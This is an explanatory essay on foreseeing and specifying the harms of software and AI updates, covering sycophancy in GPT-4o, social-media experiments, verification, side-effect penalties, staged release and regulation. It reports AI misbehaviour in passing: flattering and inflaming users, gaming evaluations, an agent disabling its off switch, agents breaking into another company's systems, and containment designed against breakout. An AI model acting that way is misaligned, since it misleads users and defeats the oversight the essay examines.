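OpenAI ran several kinds of test on an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but still released it and soon had to withdraw it. The update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

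OpenAI had tested the update in four main ways:

- It ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- It ran safety evaluations, which mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model, along with answers to questions on subjects such as suicide.
- It gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.
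- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy.

None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related issues such as emotional reliance. The update had good test results, but a few experts had a vague impression that something was wrong. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

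The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy partly to a surrogate it had added during training, a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The A/B test then relied on the same kinds of evidence, including ratings and users' preferences between answers, so behavior that training had rewarded was likely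 to score well in the test too. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A larger test of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because it wouldn't have measured the right thing. The problem was common enough to become obvious within days, and more users would only have made the company surer that people liked the update. The staff who talked to the model came closer than the test did to detecting the problem, but a feeling that something is off can't go into a specification until someone works out what is causing it.

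OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite users to try an early version first. These changes seem sensible, and the sycophancy tests should catch this problem if it returns. The company also conceded that it can't predict every issue. Its accounts of the update include no estimate of how many users it harmed, or how badly. Slower harm might not have led to complaints within a weekend.

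### Social media and well-being, two decades after release

Facebook launched in 2004, and researchers still disagree about what social media does to its users. Most studies look at correlations, which are hard to interpret because unhappy people may use social media more whether or not it makes them unhappy. Experiments are more reliable, and the best known pay people to stop using an app.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The main comparison involved about 1,700 users. Those who deactivated reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

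In a later and much larger experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one. At the end, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

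| Platform | Users recruited | Improvement from leaving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 19,857 | 0.060 |
| Instagram | 15,585 | 0.041 |

The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result no longer met the researchers' own standard after they allowed for the many other outcomes they had measured.

If emotional states follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.060 standard deviations means that a random person who left Facebook has about a 51.7% chance of feeling better than a random person who stayed. The average psychological treatment improves emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times as much. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each of two equal groups for an 80% chance of detecting the Facebook effect, so an ordinary trial with a few hundred volunteers would usually miss it. An effect this small could still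 add up to a great deal of unhappiness across a billion users.

Even this experiment measured only five extra weeks away from one platform, during a tense election, among people willing to leave for money. When one person leaves Facebook, her friends are still on it, so the result may differ from what would happen if everyone left together. People spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other phone apps, so the experiment mainly compares these platforms with other apps. Similarly, the app company's "no release" baseline might mean that users switch to a rival.

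People also disagree about what the results show about welfare, since the same data can support opposite conclusions, as with the blind hens. According to the American Economic Association, participants in the 2018 experiment needed an average of $180 to give up Facebook for a month, and some said they missed it. On a desire-based theory of welfare, that suggests Facebook was good for them. A hedonist would give more weight to their reports of feeling better without it.

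Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) found that Facebook made college students' mental health worse. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, so they could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had it with changes at colleges that didn't. Because most of a student's friends gained access at about the same time, the comparison includes effects that students had on one another. The method assumes that mental health at the two sets of colleges would otherwise have changed in the same way.

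The study appeared about 18 years after the launch and describes a product that no longer exists. Facebook had no news feed during the period the study covers, as Allcott and colleagues note in a 2025 paper. A staggered release can give good evidence about long-run effects on a whole community, but the company may have replaced the software several times before that evidence arrives.

### Asking people what could go wrong

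A test can only measure outcomes that someone has thought to measure, so companies also ask developers and outside experts to list possible harms. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible negative effects as well. The organisers replaced the statement with a checklist the following year.

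Priyanka Nanayakkara and co-authors (2021) analysed how a sample of the statements described consequences, including how specific and certain the writers were, and found recurring subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Carolyn Ashurst and co-authors (2022) collected the statements from the whole conference and compared how willing researchers in different fields and institutions were to discuss harms alongside benefits. They concluded that researchers need clearer guidance and better incentives. Both studies are useful evidence of what researchers write when a conference asks them to predict harm, but neither group set out to check the predictions against what later happened, so the studies don't show how often researchers are right.

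Other researchers have built tools that suggest possible harms. AHA!, developed by Zana Buçinca and co-authors (2023), combines ways an AI system could go wrong with the kinds of people it might affect, and turns each combination into a short story with the harm left blank. Crowd workers and a language model then fill in the blanks. For five proposed systems, this produced 4,113 descriptions of harm, and the people and the model together produced a wider variety than either did alone. Zijie Wang and co-authors (2024) tested Farsight, which shows developers news reports of similar failures and possible harms generated by a language model. In a study with 42 people building AI applications, participants were better at identifying possible harms on their own after using Farsight.

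These results are encouraging, but a longer list isn't necessarily a better forecast. Suppose a tool lists 200 harms for the app update, and eight serious harms eventually occur, five of which were on the list. The tool predicted most of the serious harms, but the other 195 harms it listed did not occur. Before release, nobody could have known which five to take seriously or that three were missing. To measure how well such tools work, researchers would have to follow many products for years after release.

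*Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, reports the conclusions of a January 2023 workshop of AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other fields. The participants thought the main obstacle to defining a safe AI system was the difficulty of predicting malfunctions and longer-term consequences. They recommended recording past incidents and working out which kinds of system tend to cause which kinds of harm. This would help developers avoid repeating known mistakes, such as a navigation app directing drivers towards a wildfire, but the paper acknowledges that it wouldn't prevent new kinds of harm.

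They expect harms to society to be the hardest to foresee, because these often come from software that works exactly as its developers intended. One person feeling worse about her body after looking at her feed may not seem serious, but the same effect on millions of people every day is. A company could find this effect in a test with a few thousand users and still dismiss it as trivial. Their categories of harm cover individuals, groups of people and society, so a developer who relied on them might never consider hens or fish.

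### When the test differs from real use

Tests of AI systems have a further weakness, since test conditions differ from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of tests before release to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be. One reason is that real tasks are more complicated than test questions, so scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The report also says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, which could hide dangerous abilities until after release. In 2026, some tests of AI agents also affected computer systems outside the test.

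A system that never tries to hide anything can still be unpredictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer with unlimited data on an AI system's behaviour in one setting could predict about its behaviour in a new one. The system is assumed to always choose what it believes is best, and to have correct beliefs about what its actions do in the observed setting.

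Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. A patient's blood pressure also affects recovery. In the original setting, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a particular level, which we can call normal, and the observer sees the following results:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with normal blood pressure who recover, as a share of all patients | 20% | 40% |
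| Other patients who recover, as a share of all patients | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 40% | 60% |

The AI chooses treatment 1. Now suppose a hospital uses it for patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. The data show how the 40% with naturally normal blood pressure respond, but nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if a drug made theirs normal. Perhaps none would recover, or all would, so the recovery rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80% with treatment 0, and from 40% to 100% with treatment 1.

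These ranges overlap, so the AI might believe that either treatment is better. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit the original data perfectly. Under the first, the AI expects 20% of the new patients to recover with treatment 0 and 80% with treatment 1, so it still chooses treatment 1. Under the second, it expects 80% to recover with treatment 0 and 40% with treatment 1, so it switches to treatment 0. More observations in the original setting would not distinguish the two sets of beliefs.

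Prediction is sometimes possible. If 90% of the original patients had normal blood pressure, the unknown part would be much smaller, and a large enough difference between the treatments would show which one the AI prefers. Watching the AI in several settings also narrows the ranges, which is a good reason to test software with varied groups of people instead of adding more people of the same kind. But the results depend on the observer knowing what the AI is trying to achieve. If the AI has learned a slightly different goal, the ranges become wider.

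Bellot and colleagues also use the counterfactual comparative account to ask what the AI's behaviour reveals about whether it believes its decisions are harmful. Behaviour gives only a range, for much the same reason that a perfect trial gives only a range for how many patients a treatment harms. Tests alone therefore cannot confirm that a chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, the requirement that would have avoided the need for a detailed world model.

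Bellot and colleagues' most pessimistic result is about changes that nobody can describe in advance. If the AI learns only that some part of its surroundings will work differently, and neither it nor the observer knows how, then the observer cannot rule out any of the AI's possible decisions, no matter how much of its past behaviour they have seen. An app that people use for decades is certain to meet changes like this. The observer could narrow down some of them by collecting new data about users once the changes have begun.

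## What developers and regulators specify instead

Nobody can verify the app company's formula, so developers and regulators use weaker requirements. Some still guarantee a fact about the world, but a much narrower one than the formula describes. Others only require a company to act in a certain way, without guaranteeing anything about what happens to Ana or a hen.

### Narrow properties that engineers can prove

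Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on eight levels, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their levels to the app.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the app |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company releases the update without any safety requirement |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system | A panel reads sample notifications and votes on them |
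| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | A language model checks each notification against "don't harm the user" |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | No notification after ten at night |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | No notification while a neural network classifies the user as distressed |
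| 5 | Many formal parts that AI writes and people audit | AI drafts hundreds of rules about sleep, spending and so on, and experts check each one |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | The company's formula, with every term defined |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | No one has written an example |

Even level 7 concerns only what humans want, so a hen's welfare counts there only if people want it to.

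Most systems that engineers have verified are at level 3. In 2013, for example, Stefan Mitsch, Khalil Ghorbal and André Platzer published proofs about robots that move among people. They proved a property called passive safety, which means that the robot is never moving when it touches an obstacle. If the robot keeps a steady speed between checks of its sensors, it may continue only while

**d > vε + v²/(2b) + V(ε + v/b)**

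Here d is the distance to the nearest person, v is the robot's speed, b is how hard it can brake, V is people's maximum speed, and ε is the time between checks. The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before it stops. The last term is how far a person could walk towards it in that time. If people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, a robot that travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and checks ten times a second must start braking when someone could be within 2.85 metres.

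The proof assumes only a top speed for people, so it doesn't require a theory of why they walk where they do. It holds as long as the brakes and sensors work, and it covers anyone the sensors detect. It doesn't rule out someone walking into a stationary robot, and a running dog breaks the assumption about speed. It also doesn't cover harm to a worker whose job the robot takes.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

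The largest public attempt to extend such proofs is probably the £59 million programme described in *Safeguarded AI*, by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan, which was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions and let it act only within agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

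ARIA has since changed the plan. In 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear in ordinary frontier models anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

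It now builds tools that help AI agents write proofs and help people audit the assumptions behind them. Ammann cites the precedent of HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. Writing such proofs by hand has been too slow for large systems, but AI may change that. By early December 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs but hadn't announced the winners of its first cybersecurity competition.

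Proofs that took less work would be valuable, but they wouldn't give the app company the knowledge of the world it lacks. One specification Ammann has in mind is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Someone would still have to define the outcome and model both acting and doing nothing. For scientific models, including models of ecosystems, she suggests verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A proof of consistency would show that a model's assumptions about a forest don't contradict each other, but the forest might still behave differently from the model.

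### Proxies and Goodhart's law

If welfare is too hard to specify, the company could choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually changes along with it. It can't see how long users sleep, but it can see how long their phones lie idle at night. Suppose that among current users, ten extra minutes of idle time go with about eight extra minutes of sleep. The company then tries out three designs and releases the one with the most idle time:

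| Design | Change in idle time | Change in sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications stop at ten | +10 minutes | +8 minutes |
| The screen dims after ten | +4 minutes | +3 minutes |
| Late videos move to the television | +40 minutes | −15 minutes |

It chooses the third design and expects users to sleep 32 minutes more, but they sleep 15 minutes less. The proxy was accurate as long as nobody tried to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy.

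In the 2000s, the government required English hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients had to wait in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when they entered the hospital.

Choosing among many designs causes a milder version of the problem even when none of them exploits a loophole. Suppose that the true effects of 1,000 designs on sleep have a standard deviation of one minute, and that the proxy measures them with an error of three minutes. If both follow bell curves, the design that scores best will appear to add about ten minutes of sleep, but on average it will really add about one, and the rest will be measurement error.

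Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to rule out specifications with unlimited scores. A system can then satisfy the specification completely and has no incentive to push the measure further. "Idle time must not fall by more than two minutes" is therefore a safer requirement than "maximise idle time". The guarantee still covers only phones, and only for the months when the company collects the data. Farmed fish would need a different proxy, such as the death rate in their pond.

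### Penalties for side effects

Another approach doesn't require anyone to list the harms. Developers give an AI agent a task and penalise it for changing its surroundings more than the task requires. Victoria Krakovna and co-authors at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018:

**d(s, s′) = (1/N) · Σ max{0, R(s′, x) − R(s, x)}**

Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s, x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from s to x, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability. If R is 1 for any state the agent can reach and 0 for the rest, pushing a box that the agent can push back adds no penalty. Breaking a vase adds a penalty of 0.5 if half of all states contain an intact vase. The agent maximises its task reward minus β times this penalty, and developers choose β.

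Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces states with goals:

**penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|**

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The goals can be random. The agent loses reward if an action makes it worse or better at achieving them, so the penalty also discourages it from gaining power. In one experiment without the penalty for gains, the agent disabled its off switch.

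The experiments also showed how much depends on the baseline. They used small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square.

- With the starting state as the baseline, the agent interfered with changes that had nothing to do with it. In a simulated restaurant, it took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
- With a baseline in which the agent had done nothing since the start, it undid its own good work. It earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent.
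- With a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the agent avoided both mistakes.

But Krakovna later pointed out a fault in the stepwise baseline. If an agent opens a door on its way out and the wind will then knock over a vase, the agent has no incentive to close the door, because once the door is open, the vase also breaks in the baseline where the agent does nothing.

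In 2020, Turner and two colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in a much larger setting, the game SafeLife. Eckersley and Carroll Wainwright had developed it from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die. With a penalty based on a single random goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, though it performed modestly worse.

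Later work has been more cautious about what such penalties can do. David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans argued in 2021 that choosing the baseline, the measure or the size of the penalty requires judgements about which changes matter. Stuart Armstrong described a loophole in which the agent builds a helper to pursue the task while its own abilities stay much the same. Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and co-authors changed the objective so that an agent also gives weight to how well others nearby will be able to pursue their own goals.

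That last change matters for the app because the original formulas measure the agent's options, not anyone's welfare. A bad night leaves Ana worse off, but the app can still do everything it could do the day before, so the penalty may be close to zero. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid side effects. It discourages only those within the period the agent's predictions cover, and the agent will still cause them if it predicts a large enough reward.

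### Collingridge's dilemma and staged release

A company can instead release the software, watch what happens and correct its mistakes. David Collingridge described the difficulty with this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people learn its effects only after so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies that are cheap to correct, since some mistakes are inevitable.

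Staged release follows this advice. Suppose an update causes seizures in one user in 100,000 within days. The company gives it to 10,000 users, then a million, then 100 million, waiting two weeks each time, before releasing it to all one billion. The first stage will probably produce no cases and the second about ten. If ten cases are enough to alert the company, it spares nearly all of the 10,000 people who would otherwise have had a seizure. But if the harm takes five years to appear, everyone will have the update long before the first case. Waiting five years at each of the three stages would delay the full release by 15 years.

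Monitoring can catch failures that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that works alone for long periods. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, and that companies must combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a model.

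Rolling back software is much easier than recalling a car, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. But a rollback doesn't undo what the software has already done to people, and users may miss the version they lose. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, so many people objected that it soon brought the model back for paying customers.

A release policy guarantees only that the company will respond to harm it notices. It protects later users better than earlier ones, and it protects animals such as deer only if someone monitors their numbers.

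### What drug regulators have and software regulators lack

Medicine has the most developed system for detecting harm after a product is released. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in the late 1950s and early 1960s, governments set up schemes for reporting suspected side effects. Doctors and patients can report them, and drug companies generally have 15 days to report serious cases.

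Analysts look for reactions that are unusually common among the reports for one drug. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio. If 50 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention seizures, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs, the ratio is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. Analysts commonly investigate further when the ratio is at least 2, there are three or more cases, and a statistical test suggests the excess isn't due to chance.

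The system misses most side effects. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that typically about 94% went unreported. At that rate, the ten seizures in the second stage of the app's release would probably lead to one report or none, and the alarm would come only in the third stage, after about 1,000 cases. Harm is even harder to detect when it takes the form of a common illness. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, because the heart attacks it caused looked like any others. The decisive evidence came from a randomised trial.

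Software has no system to match, for several reasons:

- **Exposure is unclear.** A patient knows which pill she took and when. An app may change every week and differ between users, who don't know which version they have.
- **Nobody makes a diagnosis.** Doctors examine patients, ask about their medicines and file reports in standard medical terms. No profession does this for people who sleep badly or fall out with their friends.
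- **Most developers have no duty to report.** Exceptions include makers of medical software. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend largely on news stories and volunteers.

Software companies record what users do in far more detail than any drug maker could. But the companies own these records, which track clicks rather than wellbeing. A regulator could require companies to record which user had which version and to share that information with health researchers. Without such records, it would be hard to connect doctors' reports to an update.

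### Foreseeability and reasonable care

The remaining substitutes concern conduct rather than outcomes. The oldest is the law of negligence, which in English-speaking countries makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Britain's highest court held that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can reasonably foresee are likely to injure anyone closely affected.

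Two cases about one fire show how much liability can depend on whether harm was foreseeable. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding ignited the oil, and the fire destroyed a wharf and damaged other ships. The wharf's owners lost their claim in 1961 because, on the evidence in their case, nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the oil would burn on water. The owners of the damaged ships won in 1966 because they showed that a competent engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire, and that stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

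The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

**B < P · L**

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If fixing a fault costs $50,000 and the fault has a 1-in-100 chance of causing $20 million of injuries, the expected loss is $200,000 and the company should fix it. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $20,000 and leaving the fault isn't negligent. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, because they seldom know P.

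Under negligence law, an app company should consider how late notifications affect sleep, which any developer can foresee, but it needn't consider how its users' phones will alter the paths of storms. The law therefore excludes unpredictable effects without settling whether they matter morally. It also excludes most welfare losses. Courts are reluctant to compensate distress that falls short of a recognised illness, and they treat an injury to an animal as damage to its owner's property.

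### Risk duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, even if no one has been hurt. They must reduce these risks to an acceptable level, keep doing so throughout the system's life, and monitor the system after release. They must normally report serious incidents within 15 days, much as drug makers do. These duties aren't yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

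A recipe app wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but it would still have to obey a ban in the Act that has applied since February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. They can use the code of practice to show that they comply. Its signatories decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same process for the EU's systemic risks and for "catastrophic" risks under a Californian law, which covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

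OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a higher threshold, counting a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk under this framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Half an hour of lost sleep for each of a billion users would not meet several of these criteria, however large the total. The criteria may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing a new version.

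### Safety cases

Safety-critical industries often require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so regulators can examine an argument instead of a list of test results.

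OpenAI proposed safety cases for training AI models on 29 September 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures for alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include penalising models that cheat on their tasks, keeping records that no model can alter, and using monitors that pause a training run automatically. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal covers only the reinforcement learning stage of training, not the release of the finished model.

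OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had begun to use safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company's containment measures suggest how a safety case might work. The claim could be that a model in training can't reach the internet. The argument is that it would have to get past three barriers: a sandbox that limits what it may do, a virtual machine that isolates it from the computer, and a network that cuts the whole cluster off. The evidence comes from attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out.

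If each barrier failed in one run in 1,000, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in one run in a billion. But a model clever enough to find a flaw in one barrier is more likely to find flaws in the others, so the actual probability could be much higher. A safety case helps by making the assumption of independence explicit, so that a reviewer can challenge it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice.

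Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. These limits concern how capable a system is and whether people can control it, so an ordinary app could make millions of people slightly unhappier without exceeding them.

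The duties differ in whom they protect and for how long:

| Duty | Whose welfare it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | People, and owners of damaged property | Until the time for bringing a claim runs out, in England usually three years after a person learns of an injury |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | The life of the system |
| EU code of practice | Mainly the public in the EU, with non-human welfare as an optional consideration | The life of the model |
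| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | People, if thousands could die or suffer grave injury, or if economic damage is enormous | Mainly sudden or irreversible harm |
| OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 | Anyone a model could harm during training | The training run |

### Harm despite compliance

A company can perform all of these duties and still leave people worse off. In 1947 two patients in an English hospital were paralysed after an anaesthetic injection. The court found that disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic's glass containers through cracks too fine to see. The patients lost their case, *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), because the court judged the accident by the knowledge available in 1947, when nobody knew this could happen.

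His remark contains the usual defence of duties of process, which is that a rule can guide a developer only if she can tell, when she acts, whether she is following it. The app company can check whether it ran a test, read the complaints or fixed a known fault, but not whether a deer will die in 2090. A law against causing that death would give the company no guidance except to release nothing.

The defence is sound when nobody could have discovered the harm, but weaker when a company could have discovered it and didn't look, because a company can stay ignorant by avoiding research. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A regulator could likewise require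 long studies, holdout groups and records of who had which version, even if no software company uses them all today. Developers are able to take each of these measures, and doing so helps later developers foresee more harms.

Lawmakers can also decide who pays for harm separately from what a company must do. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects even if they weren't careless. It covers medically recognised psychological harm and allows claims for up to 25 years when an injury is slow to appear. But the victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, which is hard for an injury like insomnia. In most cases a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.
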